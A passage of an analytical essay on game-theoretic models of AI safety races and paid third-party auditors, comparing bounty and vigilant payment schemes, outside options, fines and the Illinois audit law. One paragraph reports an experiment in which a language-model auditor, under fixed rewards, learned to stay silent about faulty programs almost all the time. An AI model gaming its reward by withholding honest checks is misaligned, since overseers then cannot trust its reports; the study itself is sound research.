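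More competitors make the dilemma worse. With N developers, a safe one gets a share of the prize only if all the others are safe, while an unsafe one splits it only with other unsafe ones. The upper threshold becomes

risk > 1 − 1/(N × H × s)

where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. With two developers, N × H is 3, as before. With five developers and s = 1.5, the threshold rises to 94%, and with six to about 95%. The lower threshold stays at 33%, so almost any serious risk now falls in the dilemma zone.

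In a long race, where the prize is so distant that revenue along the way matters more, speed loses much of its value. Developers can also keep each other safe by taking precautions only as long as their rivals do. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, with no outside monitoring, this conditional strategy beats recklessness at any risk above 25%, although the developers would jointly prefer to take risks up to 50%. The case for forcing developers to be safe therefore depends partly on how close they think the prize is. In some long races, looser monitoring would serve the developers' own interests, though that conclusion again leaves out harm to the public.

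### What detection changes

Han and colleagues model simple monitoring, where an unsafe developer that gets caught loses its revenue for that round. This has almost no effect when the prize is large. In one simulation, developers still cut corners even though monitors catch unsafe conduct half the time and the risk of disaster is 60%. A developer that gets caught loses only a few units of revenue, while cutting corners improves its chance at the whole prize, so it fails the one-firm test by a wide margin.

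In Bova and colleagues' model, an auditor that catches an unsafe developer slows it to a fraction of the safe speed. The paper's payoff table omits s from the entry for an unsafe developer facing a safe one, although without detection that entry should match Han and colleagues' figure. The table below restores s and uses a prize of 100 per round, s = 1.5 and a risk of 60%. It ignores the small cost of safety and assumes that caught developers slow to half the safe speed.

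| A developer's own conduct | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, no detection | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe, no detection | 60 | 30 |
| Safe, detection rate 60% | 50 | 40 |
| Unsafe, detection rate 60% | 44 | 25.2 |

Without detection, cutting corners pays better whatever the rival does, and both developers end up with 30 instead of 50.

With detection, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival has a 60% chance that the auditor slows the rival down. The safe developer is then twice as fast and wins two times out of three, so it earns 0.6 × 2/3 × 100 = 40. An unsafe developer facing a safe rival escapes the auditor 40% of the time and then avoids disaster 40% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.4 × 150 = 24. If the auditor catches it, it still wins one time in three, which adds 0.6 × 1/3 × 100 = 20. Two unsafe developers earn 25.2 each, or 19.2 if they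 win nothing when the auditor catches both, as one of the paper's footnotes assumes.

The safe row now adds up to 90 and the unsafe row to 69.2, so safety is risk-dominant. It is also the better choice whatever the rival does, since 50 is more than 44 and 40 is more than 25.2. Much of the change comes from the second column, where the rival is unsafe. Detection makes cutting corners less profitable and also protects a careful developer from losing everything to a careless one.

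Most of the change again happens within a few percentage points. Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium when the chance of detection reaches 37.5% and becomes risk-dominant at about 41%. By 42%, mutual corner-cutting is no longer an equilibrium.

Detection again has less effect when there are few developers. At the learning rate Bova and colleagues use (β = 0.02), an industry of fifty developers goes from practically never safe without detection to practically always safe with it, but an industry of ten goes only from being safe about 1% of the time to 83%. Their simulations show the same pattern.

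A detection rate of 60% also lowers the risk above which copying favours safety from 78% to about 41%, close to the 33% above which developers are jointly better off being safe. Bova and colleagues conclude that a rate of around 60% best aligns developers' behaviour with society's interest, and that a higher one can cause overregulation. With a detection rate of 80%, developers would choose safety at a risk of 25%, even though two unaudited racers would earn 56 each and two safe developers 50. But this measure of society's interest again includes only developers' earnings, and harm to the public would justify a higher rate.

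All these figures are based on a fixed detection rate. In the inspection game, inspectors cut back once firms behave well, and an AI auditor could do the same by letting its tools go out of date. Whether it does may depend on whether the government pays it only for catching unsafe conduct (a bounty incentive) or pays it unless it misses unsafe conduct (a vigilant incentive).

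## A model in which auditors and firms adapt to each other

Bova and colleagues built their model to compare these two schemes. It contains 50 auditors and 50 AI firms, and the law requires every firm to work with an auditor. Each auditor first chooses whether to invest, as in the earlier example of good tools and paper checks. Auditors that invest are high-quality and detect 60% of unsafe conduct in the main simulations, while low-quality auditors detect none. The firms see this choice before they make their own, but the government can't tell which auditors are high-quality.

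Each firm either develops safely every time, cuts corners every time, or develops safely only when its auditor is high-quality. The firms run the same race as in the previous section, with a prize of 100 per round, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster. These values lie in the dilemma zone, where the conditional strategy works well because a firm does better by developing safely when the detection rate is 60% and by cutting corners when it is zero.

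### Two ways of paying auditors

Without government money, a high-quality auditor earns −1 for each firm it audits and a low-quality one earns 0. Paying every auditor the same amount would leave that gap unchanged, so the government has to tie its payments to something it can observe.

A bounty incentive pays the auditor 1.2 for each unsafe firm it catches. (Bova and colleagues' 2023 preprint uses this name, and the 2024 journal version calls it an adversarial incentive.) A vigilant incentive pays every auditor 1.2 per firm and takes the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. The auditors' earnings then depend on what the firms do:

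| Firms' strategy | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The −0.28 is the loss of 1 plus a 60% chance of a bounty of 1.2. The −0.57 comes from a formula that squares the 60% detection rate, so the auditor keeps its payment only 36% of the time.

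### Why bounties fail

Backward induction gives the result for bounties. If the auditor is low-quality, conditional firms cut corners, but the auditor catches none of them and earns 0. If it is high-quality, the same firms behave safely, so it still catches nobody and earns −1. The auditor therefore doesn't invest, and the firms stay unsafe.

The size of the bounty doesn't affect this comparison. With a bounty of 1,000, a high-quality auditor would still get −1, because its tools deter the conduct it is paid to catch. If low-quality auditors occasionally caught an unsafe firm, a larger bounty would increase their advantage.

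In the simulations too, when auditors invest, firms soon become safe, so the auditors find nothing to catch and abandon their tools. The population then stays almost permanently with low-quality auditors and unsafe firms. Bova and colleagues add that AI auditors would repeatedly have to decide whether to invest, because each new capability calls for new tests. An auditor that once deterred its clients from unsafe behavior could let its methods go out of date and still give the public an impression of safety.

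A rating system creates the same incentive as a bounty if it gives its best marks to auditors who expose unsafe firms and those marks bring in future work. Auditors would then also have a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when firms are careful and real violations are scarce.

Software companies, including OpenAI, run similar programs called bug bounties, which pay outside researchers who report security flaws. But a company wants to know about these flaws and usually faces nothing worse than the cost of fixing them, so it has no reason to behave differently when skilled researchers are looking. Bova and colleagues expect this to change if a regulator starts punishing companies for what the researchers find.

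### Why the order of moves matters

In the inspection game, a larger reward for catching violations led to fewer violations. The difference is that firms in that game had to act without knowing whether an inspector would come.

Suppose that firms in the present model could not see their auditor's quality. An auditor that bought the tools would spend 1 and collect the bounty from 60% of the unsafe firms, so it would break even when

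share of unsafe firms = 1 / (0.6 × bounty)

The share of unsafe firms would settle around 33% with a bounty of 5 and around 17% with a bounty of 10. A bounty of 1.2 would be too small to pay for the tools even if every firm were unsafe. When firms can see the auditor's quality, all of them are unsafe at any of these bounties.

Whether moving first helps an inspector depends on what the inspector wants. *Recursive inspection games* analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. An inspector who moves first by committing to a random schedule can get the other side to obey the rules for as long as inspections remain. This is good for an inspector who wants compliance but bad for one who benefits from catching violations, as in Andreozzi's version of the game, discussed earlier.

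Visible quality also makes the vigilant scheme better than a bounty. If firms couldn't see quality, buying tools would be worth 0.6 × 1.2 per unsafe firm to an auditor under either scheme, provided the government withdrew the vigilant payment separately for each miss. Each catch would earn the auditor 1.2 under a bounty and prevent a loss of 1.2 under the vigilant scheme. The vigilant scheme would therefore cost the government more without giving auditors a stronger reason to invest.

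Firms can probably judge their auditors fairly well, since they provide access, see which tests the auditors run and answer their questions. It is less clear that the government can't. Bova and colleagues concede that if good audits are very expensive, the government may be able to recognise a high-quality auditor before it has audited anyone, for example by how much the auditor spends. The government could then pay for quality directly, without either scheme.

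In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a game of the hidden kind on language models. They trained two copies of a small model together. One wrote programs, and the other either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. In one run with fixed rewards, the auditing model earned 1 point for exposing a real bug, lost 1 for a test that failed a correct program, and lost 2 for an invalid test. Staying silent about a faulty program had no penalty, and midway through training the auditing model was silent 99.7% of the time.

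The paper's explanation is that correct programs had become common, which left too little to catch. This can't be the whole story, because about 60% of the programming model's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end of training. The penalties for false alarms, combined with free silence, probably mattered more. A single training run can't settle the question, but it does point to a problem with bounties. A government that fines auditors for invented violations, as it would have to, also makes honest checking less attractive. In Agarwal and colleagues' equations, the equilibrium share of bad work is

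(cost of checking + penalty for a false alarm) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If checking costs 1 and a catch earns 5, the share is 20% with no penalty for false alarms and 33% with a penalty of 1.

### How large a vigilant payment has to be

With conditional firms, a high-quality auditor under the vigilant scheme always keeps its payment, because its clients are safe. A low-quality auditor's clients are unsafe, so it keeps the payment only if it happens to catch them. Writing g for the payment, high quality pays better when

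high-quality profit + g > low-quality profit + g × (low-quality detection rate)²

Moving the terms with g to one side gives

g > (low-quality profit − high-quality profit) / (1 − (low-quality detection rate)²)

The profit gap in the paper is 1 and low-quality auditors detect nothing, so any payment above 1 is enough. Bova and colleagues use 1.2 to make auditors learn faster.

The square in this condition is doubtful. According to the printed table, a high-quality auditor whose clients are always unsafe earns −1 + 0.36 × g, which beats the low-quality auditor's 0 only when the payment exceeds 2.78. But the appendix reports that auditors in this situation invest at a payment of 2, where the formula gives −0.28. Squaring would make sense if an auditor watched two racing firms and lost its whole payment for missing either one. If it lost the payment only for the firm it missed, it would earn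 −1 + 0.6 × g, which exceeds 0 once the payment is above 1.67. That fits the appendix, so the simulations may have used the unsquared rate.

The main result survives, because both versions require a payment above 1 when low-quality auditors detect nothing. The versions come apart when cheap audits have some value:

| Low-quality detection rate | Minimum payment, squared | Minimum payment, unsquared |
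|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.19 | 1.67 |

At slightly more than 40%, even a low-quality auditor would catch enough to push firms towards safety, so there would be less reason to pay for a better one.

A government could combine the schemes by putting part of the money into bounties. In the simulations, auditing still worked when that part was 10% but collapsed when it was 20%. This follows from the condition above. Good auditors never collect bounties, so they depend on the vigilant part of the payment, which is 1.08 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. Only the first exceeds the profit gap of 1. The breaking point therefore depends on the total payment. If the total were 2, putting 20% into bounties would leave a vigilant part of 1.6, which still exceeds the gap, although the money spent on bounties would still be wasted.

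### Why some auditors stay low-quality

By backward induction, every auditor should invest under the vigilant scheme and every firm should be safe. The simulated populations do worse than this because they go round a loop:

1. Auditors are high-quality and firms are conditional. A firm that is always safe earns exactly as much as a conditional one, so it can spread by luck. One such firm among fifty has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over the population.
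2. When all firms are always safe, there is no unsafe conduct to miss. A low-quality auditor then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, so auditors drop their tools.
3. With nobody checking, firms that cut corners earn more, and unsafe conduct returns.
4. If the unsafe firms are conditional, an auditor that invests makes its clients safe and earns 0.2 instead of 0, so high quality spreads again. If they are always unsafe, it would earn −0.57. Recovery then has to wait until the conditional strategy spreads by luck.

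With the paper's parameter values, the speed advantage restored to firms' payoffs, and a learning rate of 1 for auditors, auditors are high-quality about 58% of the time and firms are safe about 61% of the time. A third of the time, low-quality auditors face firms that are always unsafe. Under bounties, firms are almost never safe.

The auditors' learning rate is a guess. The paper's appendix mentions separate rates for firms and auditors, but its table of values lists only one, 0.02. That rate suits firms, whose payoffs differ by tens of points. Auditors' payoffs differ by about 1, so at 0.02 they would copy one another almost at random. Bounties would then keep firms safe about 30% of the time, which contradicts the published result. The choice of rate matters little within a reasonable range, and a rate of 5 raises the share of high-quality auditors only to 63%.

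The loop starts because the government learns nothing about auditors while firms are safe. It could keep learning by planting flaws for auditors to find, but this would be expensive. At a payment of 1.2, tools would save at most 0.72, which is less than they cost, even if every audit contained a planted flaw. At a payment of 5, a third of all audits would need a planted flaw for tools to cover their cost.

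### Over-regulation and the choice of sanction

Auditing can also slow firms that would do better by taking risks. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation and look for a payment, detection rate and sanction that keep it small.

Average welfare in the model jumps once the payment exceeds 1, because high-quality auditors then survive. Much larger payments reduce welfare again, because they keep auditors investing even where firms stay unsafe anyway. The auditors then punish firms without deterring them.

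The best detection rate, about 60%, assumes that firms caught cutting corners slow to half the safe speed. A harsher sanction needs less detection. For a 60% risk of disaster and a speed advantage of 1.5, copying begins to favour safety at these rates:

| Sanction for a firm that is caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Excluded from the race | 24% |
| Slowed to half the safe speed | 41% |
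| Slowed to the safe speed | 63% |

Going by the table, exclusion seems the better choice, since auditors of new technology will probably miss a lot. But Bova and colleagues consider excluding powerful companies unrealistic, and point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it lost competition cases. They prefer extra security checks and requirements that slow a firm down but leave it some chance of catching up, and would reserve a shutdown for extreme recklessness.

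The amount of over-regulation depends on which losses are counted. As an illustration, the paper assumes that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4, and concludes that auditing would mostly over-regulate. At that speed advantage, the dilemma zone begins at a risk of 75%, so under the model it is better to let firms race at a 50% risk of disaster. This is defensible only if a disaster hurts nobody except the firm that causes it.

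Bova and colleagues relax that assumption in two ways. In one version, a disaster harms every AI firm, for example by provoking a government backlash. This enlarges the dilemma zone and makes firms easier to deter. If either of two unsafe firms can ruin both, each survives with probability (1 − risk)². With a speed advantage of 1.5, they are then jointly better off being safe at any risk above 18%, compared with 33% before. Copying favours safety above a risk of 71%, instead of 78%.

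In the other version, the public bears a cost that firms ignore. When this cost equals 20% of what society gains from having the technology as soon as possible, auditing improves welfare across a much wider range of cases. With larger costs, over-regulation matters little, and higher payments and detection rates become worthwhile. According to the 2023 preprint, the public's costs change how the outcome is assessed but not how firms behave, because firms don't pay these costs or face auditors who are paid to consider them. A government that wants less risk than firms would choose still has to require it through stricter targets, stronger sanctions or more detection.

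### Private auditors compared with a government regulator

The paper also replaces the private auditors with a government regulator that always has good tools and the same 60% detection rate. The regulator does better in the dilemma zone because it never gives up its tools, which eliminates the lapses and leaves practically every firm safe.

Outside the zone, permanent detection does worse by the paper's measure. At a 10% risk of disaster, two firms that cut corners with no auditing earn 67.5 each. With permanent 60% detection they still cut corners, because that pays better whatever the rival does, but sanctions reduce their earnings to 49.2. Private auditors paid 1.2 under the vigilant scheme would stop using the tools, since they earn −0.57 with them and 0 without, and the firms would keep their 67.5. Bova and colleagues regard this as a safeguard for a government that doesn't know how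 dangerous a technology is, because the auditors stop by themselves if the danger turns out to be low.

However, the auditors respond to whether they can deter firms, not to how dangerous the technology is for everyone else. Firms are hardest to deter when skipping safety work saves them a lot of time and exposes them to little of the harm. If the public bears most of the harm, auditors will give up in some of the cases where society needs them most, and a regulator that keeps its tools is the safer choice. The paper's case for private auditors therefore holds only if the harm to outsiders is small.

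The comparison also assumes that both arrangements detect equally well, although competition might give private auditors better tests. But the vigilant scheme works only if the government monitors AI firms itself, and the comparison leaves out the cost of that monitoring. Bova and colleagues accept that the two arrangements are complements, because somebody has to check the auditors.

### Discovering what auditors missed

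In the payoff table, a low-quality auditor with unsafe clients always loses its payment. This means that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only some of them, a low-quality auditor that detects nothing keeps its money the rest of the time, and the condition becomes

g > profit gap / probability that the government discovers a miss

A payment of 1.2 works only if the government finds more than 83% of misses. The payment has to exceed 2 if the government finds half of them, and 10 if it finds a tenth. Every auditor receives this payment for every firm, so weak government monitoring makes the scheme expensive even when nothing goes wrong.

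Accidents reveal some of the problems that auditors miss. If accidents were the only way to discover them, the probability of discovery would equal the risk of disaster, and the government would learn which auditors were careless only after the harm was done. Agarwal and colleagues suggest hidden random reviews of work that the auditor has passed. In an AI audit market, a government team could re-examine a sample of approved systems without telling the auditor which ones. The team would need tools at least as good as a high-quality auditor's, but it would examine far fewer systems.

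The model leaves out false alarms, which matters under vigilant incentives. An auditor that declared every client unsafe would never miss an unsafe one, so it could keep its payment without buying any tools. To prevent this, the government would have to verify accusations as well as approvals.

### Bribes and the few large firms

The vigilant scheme gives auditors only a small incentive to stay honest. An auditor that drops its tools saves 1 and loses 1.2, a net loss of 0.2. A firm whose rival is safe earns 50 by staying safe and 60 by cutting corners unobserved, a gain of 10. If both sets of figures are in the same monetary units, the firm could pay its auditor up to fifty times what the auditor would lose.

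Bova and colleagues don't model such deals, though they warn that a large enough prize could outweigh anything the government offers. They argue that a market with many auditors and overlapping duties would be harder to corrupt than a single public regulator. But a firm with one auditor only has to win over that auditor, and a handful of frontier developers may not provide enough business for overlapping audits. Firms in the model also don't choose their auditors. If they could, they would not need a bribe, because they could hire a low-quality auditor.

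The last assumption is that auditors and firms learn by imitation. The paper defends this as a first approximation, while acknowledging that large AI companies may plan ahead instead of copying their peers. Planning ahead doesn't change the results for bounties, which still lead to low-quality auditors and unsafe firms. But under vigilant incentives, players who plan ahead would avoid the loop, and every firm would be safe instead of about 61% of them. However, companies able to plan that far ahead could also see that a lenient auditor is worth paying for.

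## What the model predicts when auditors can stay out

Auditors in this model choose how good to be, but not whether to do something else. Bova and colleagues assume that auditors would earn 0 elsewhere, which is also what a low-quality auditor earns without government money. On that assumption, any vigilant payment above 1 is enough to make auditors invest and keep them in the market. Bova and colleagues concede that the assumption is unlikely to hold, and that auditors may dislike a business that one missed violation could ruin.

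### Adding an outside option

Suppose that an auditor could earn w elsewhere for the effort of auditing one firm. Firms develop safely only if their auditor is high-quality, and the government discovers every miss. A high-quality auditor then earns the payment g minus 1, and a low-quality one earns 0, so

high-quality auditors enter if g − 1 ≥ w

low-quality auditors enter if 0 ≥ w

The table below extends Bova and colleagues' model, using their payoffs. They don't make this calculation themselves. An auditor that "breaks even" earns the same as it would elsewhere.

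| Outside option | Payment of 1.2 | Payment of 1.5 | Payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Both kinds can enter | Both kinds can enter | Both kinds can enter |
| 0 | High-quality enter, low-quality break even | High-quality enter, low-quality break even | High-quality enter, low-quality break even |
| 0.5 | Nobody | High-quality break even | High-quality only |
| 1 | Nobody | Nobody | High-quality break even |

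An auditor has a negative outside option if it would lose money by leaving the market, perhaps because it has signed a long lease or because audits bring in other business. Low-quality auditors in that position earn less than high-quality ones but still prefer to stay, so a developer that wants a lenient auditor can find one.

With an outside option of 0.5, the payment has to be at least 1.5 instead of just over 1, and no auditors enter below that. At a payment of 2, only high-quality auditors enter. Good outside options can therefore remove low-quality auditors without anyone identifying them, which the government can't do in this model.

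This sorting works only if the government discovers most misses. If it discovered half of them, a low-quality auditor would earn an average of 0.6 from a payment of 1.2. With an outside option of 0.5, it would enter the market, while a high-quality auditor would stay out because entering would earn it only 0.2.

Sorting also fails when every firm is safe whatever its auditor does, because low-quality auditors then keep the whole payment. This can restart the loop of complacency and relapse. With a payment of 2, an outside option of 0.5 and the same learning rates as before, firms are safe about 65% of the time, compared with 66% if auditors can't leave. The main difference is therefore that firms face no auditors in the bad periods, instead of low-quality ones.

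The effect is larger if an auditor loses its payment only for the firm it missed, as the paper's appendix seems to assume. Firms are then safe 91% of the time if auditors can't leave and 69% if they can. A high-quality auditor earns 0.2 from firms that are always unsafe. That is enough to make buying tools worthwhile for a low-quality auditor, but not enough to attract a team that earns 0.5 elsewhere.

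### When better teams have better alternatives

So far, any team could choose to do high- or low-quality work. The results get worse if only strong teams can do high-quality work and those teams also have the best offers elsewhere. In the next table, weak teams have an outside option of −0.5.

| Strong teams' outside option | Payment of 1.2 | Payment of 1.5 | Payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong and weak | Strong and weak | Strong and weak |
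| 0.5 | Weak only | Weak, strong break even | Strong and weak |
| 1 | Weak only | Weak only | Weak, strong break even |

Payments that would have left the market empty now fill it with weak teams. A government that judged the market only by the number of auditors would think it healthy in every cell. Weak teams leave only if their alternatives pay more than 0, which the payment scheme does nothing to ensure.

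The first entrants may also do worse than in these tables, because they may meet firms that have never faced a good auditor and still cut corners. The payment then has to compensate auditors for the violations that even good tools miss. The payment needed depends on whether the detection rate is squared, as it is in the paper's printed formula.

| Outside option | Payment needed if firms respond to good audits | If firms are always unsafe, unsquared | If firms are always unsafe, squared |
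|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.56 |

An audit market may therefore need more money to start than to keep going.

### What developers do if nobody enters

If audits are optional and no auditors enter the market, nobody detects developers who cut corners. In the example used earlier, both developers would cut corners and earn 30 each instead of 50. Low-quality auditors would lead to the same conduct, but they would also hand out certificates that mislead the public.

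*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private regulators that would compete with one another and operate alongside existing law. The scheme as a whole would compete with the status quo, which developers would presumably stay with if no competent regulator entered.

If the law requires developers to have an auditor, they have a strong reason to offer auditors higher fees. A developer without an auditor can't launch and loses a prize worth around 50 per round, while an auditor costs about 1. At a government payment of 1.2 and an outside option of 0.5, an extra fee of 0.3 attracts a high-quality auditor and an extra 0.5 attracts a low-quality one. The high-quality auditor needs a smaller extra fee because the government pays part of its income.

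That difference of 0.2 is small compared with the 10 that a developer gains by cutting corners against a safe rival, so many developers would pay it if they could choose their own auditors. A mandate can therefore end the shortage of auditors without producing good audits.

The government could also fail to enforce the mandate. If it postpones the deadline, developers are back in the optional case. If it only fines developers for launching without an audit, those that expect to earn more than the fine will do so anyway.

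When Illinois was considering its audit law, industry groups objected that there might be no auditors to hire. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the requirement impossible to meet because there were no certified auditors or recognised standards, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026), from CCIA, another technology trade group, asked the state to establish first whether qualified auditors exist.

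The problem with CCIA's suggestion is that auditors may wait for a mandate before they enter the market, so a survey taken beforehand would find few of them. In response to the industry's argument, *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits begin only in 2028, and that the requirement will itself encourage people to develop expertise and standards.

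Lead time helps established developers more than new ones. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a developer that first qualifies as large after the start date has 90 days to engage an auditor. That is too short for a new audit firm to build tools, so the developer will depend on auditors already in the market.

Brundage and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They want demand to make the market grow, but warn that requirements auditors cannot meet encourage them to cut corners. They recommend that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for regular public estimates of how many audits the market can supply at a given quality, so that legislators can set requirements to match.

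### The cost of good tools

The paper's appendix varies several of the model's assumptions. None of these simulations lets auditors leave, but some of the results bear on entry.

One simulation changes the profit gap between low-quality and high-quality auditors. If the gap is zero, high-quality auditing becomes the norm. If it is larger than the payment, vigilant incentives can't sustain high-quality auditing. With an outside option above 0, the gap matters even more, because the payment has to cover both:

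g ≥ profit gap + w

Halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 would let high-quality auditors enter at a payment of 1.2 even if they could earn 0.7 elsewhere.

Bova and colleagues can't say how large the gap is. Developers may pay more for an auditor they expect to judge them favourably, which would widen the gap. They may also pay more for a prestigious auditor, especially if a rival can show its users that its audit was more relevant and reliable. The paper has no data on which motive is stronger.

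A small gap has a drawback in the model, because auditors with cheap tools keep using them even where they can't deter unsafe conduct. The market then loses the automatic withdrawal of auditors that Bova and colleagues regard as its advantage over a government regulator.

### Fines for negligent auditors

Bova and colleagues also simulate a fine on auditors for disasters they fail to prevent. With a fine of 5, low-quality auditing disappears except where the risk of disaster is very low. They suggest these fines could be much smaller than fines on developers, because auditors have less to gain from the technology.

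The result depends on auditors being unable to leave. Suppose a low-quality auditor pays the fine whenever an unsafe client causes a disaster. At a 60% risk, its expected loss is 3. Buying good tools for 1 would then be worthwhile even without a government payment. But an auditor that could earn 0 elsewhere would rather leave than lose 1 or 3. A fine can therefore replace the part of the payment that encourages quality, but not the part that persuades auditors to participate.

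Bova and colleagues warn that if high-quality auditors also risk large fines, there may be no participation in the market at all. This is a conjecture that they did not simulate. In their units, a high-quality auditor earns a profit of 0.2 when it is paid 1.2, so a 4% chance of an undeserved fine of 5 would be enough to wipe out that profit.

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to withdraw selectively. Auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most useful, because they have far less capital than developers and their liability may be out of proportion to their fees. A developer whose share price fell after an honest but unfavourable finding could also sue the auditor.

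Fines are less likely to drive out good auditors if they fall on auditors that did bad work. In the model in *Audit the Auditors* (2026), auditors work harder when the people who rely on their reports have better information of their own, because bad work is more likely to bring a penalty. Better information about AI incidents might also help clear auditors that did their job, although they could still fear being sued.

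### Fewer auditors or fewer developers

Reducing the number of auditors from fifty to ten made no difference in the simulations. This is weak evidence about a real market with few auditors, because auditors in the model don't compete for clients. Their number affects only how they learn from one another.

Bova and colleagues conjecture that if the model included competition, a smaller share of auditors would be high-quality when there are few of them. They suspect that established auditors would feel less need to innovate and might buy up new rivals, though they acknowledge that large firms can also afford more research. But auditors in a small market would also lose more if they lost their licence, as in the earlier example of six developers.

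In the paper's simulations, reducing the number of AI firms from fifty to ten led to fewer high-quality auditors in the dilemma zone, where society needs them, and more where risks are low. With the payoffs and learning rates used earlier and a payment of 1.2, the share of time with high-quality auditors falls from 58% to about 35%, and the share of time in which firms are safe falls from 61% to about 38%.

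This happens because the loop starts more often. A firm that is always safe has a 1 in 10 chance of taking over among ten firms, compared with 1 in 50 among fifty. The exact figures again depend on the assumption that developers learn by imitation.

### Comparing ways to bring auditors in

At a payment of 1.2 and an outside option of 0.5, a high-quality auditor would earn 0.3 too little to enter the market. The next table shows what auditors earn under three ways of closing that gap.

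| Change | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor, if firms respond to quality | Low-quality auditor, if all firms are always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Payment raised to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Entry subsidy of 0.3 per audit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Good tools cheaper by 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

Cheaper tools, such as government-funded shared tests or computing time, look best by this measure because only auditors that use them benefit. But an audit can also be cheap because it is shallow. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the Illinois audit as relatively modest, since it checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. Auditors will find that easier to supply, but if it catches less than about 41% of unsafe conduct, firms that copy one another will still tend towards cutting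 corners in the example above.

An entry subsidy has to be at least 0.3 to attract high-quality auditors and at most 0.5 to keep low-quality ones out. The width of this range equals the high-quality auditor's profit, so it shrinks to zero as the vigilant payment approaches 1. A subsidy that the government could take back after a miss would avoid this problem, but it would in effect be a vigilant payment. Temporary support makes most sense for the first entrants, who need a payment of at least 2.5 before firms have learned to respond to them and 1.5 afterwards.

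Limits on liability help only if liability is what keeps auditors out. For an auditor with a 6% chance of an undeserved fine of 5, full protection is worth 0.3, as much as the other remedies. If protection covered careless auditors too, it would remove the fine that deters carelessness. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a safe harbour, a legal protection that applies only to auditors who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

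Another approach is to recruit people who would earn less elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the extra income. This would weaken the link between skill and outside pay that lets weak teams crowd the market. The effect may not last, since a year of audit experience also makes a researcher worth more to a developer.

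## How a right to opt out changes the effect of rewards and penalties

If audits are voluntary, a developer can join the scheme and meet its standard, join and cut corners, or not join at all. Game theorists have studied this kind of choice for more than two decades. They have found that much smaller penalties can produce full cooperation when players are free to opt out, which looks encouraging for voluntary schemes.

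### Contribute, free-ride or stay out

In a public goods game, players can pay into a common pool. The pool grows by some multiple, and everyone in the game gets an equal share whether they paid or not. In an audit scheme, the pool could be the public's trust in a certificate. Developers build that trust by doing safety work, but a developer that holds the same certificate and cuts corners also benefits from it.

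*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) adds to the public goods game the option of staying out for a fixed income. In one example, groups have up to five players, the pool triples, and staying out pays 1. Each player gains 2 if all five contribute 1, and 0 if nobody contributes. Staying out is therefore better than being in a group of free-riders but worse than being in a group of contributors.

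When players copy those who earn more, the population goes round in a cycle:

1. When most players contribute, free-riders get the same share without paying, so free-riding spreads.
2. When most players free-ride, the pool is nearly empty and staying out pays better.
3. When most players stay out, the few who take part meet in small groups. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the player who made it, compared with 0.6 in a group of five. Contributing now pays for itself, so it spreads.

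The cycle keeps cooperation from dying out, but Hauert and colleagues find that over a full cycle players earn on average exactly what they would have earned by staying out. If the pool is multiplied by two or less, cooperation appears only in short bursts.

### Adding an institution

*The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues) combines the right to stay out with an institution that punishes free-riders or rewards contributors. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) then classifies every outcome the model can produce.

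Each participant pays the institution an entrance fee. Contributions go only to the other participants, so contributing never pays for itself, even in a small group. Before any penalties or rewards, the payoffs are:

contributor: multiplier × cost × (share of contributors among the other participants) − cost − fee

free-rider: multiplier × cost × (share of contributors among the other participants) − fee

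outsider: 0

The institution has a fixed budget for each participant, called the incentive per head. It divides the total equally among the free-riders as penalties or among the contributors as rewards. The penalty is therefore

penalty for each free-rider = (participants × incentive per head) / free-riders

A lone free-rider in a group of n bears the whole penalty, which is n times the incentive per head. Free-riding alone is therefore worse than contributing once the incentive per head exceeds the first threshold, c/n, where c is the cost of contributing. If everyone free-rides, each player bears only the incentive per head and would avoid just that amount by contributing. Contributing alone is therefore better than free-riding only if the incentive per head exceeds the second threshold, c.

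The example in both papers has five players, a multiplier of 3, a cost of 1 and a fee of 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.2 and 1. Each player earns 1.5 if all five contribute and loses 0.5, before penalties, if all five free-ride.

### Why small penalties are enough when players can leave

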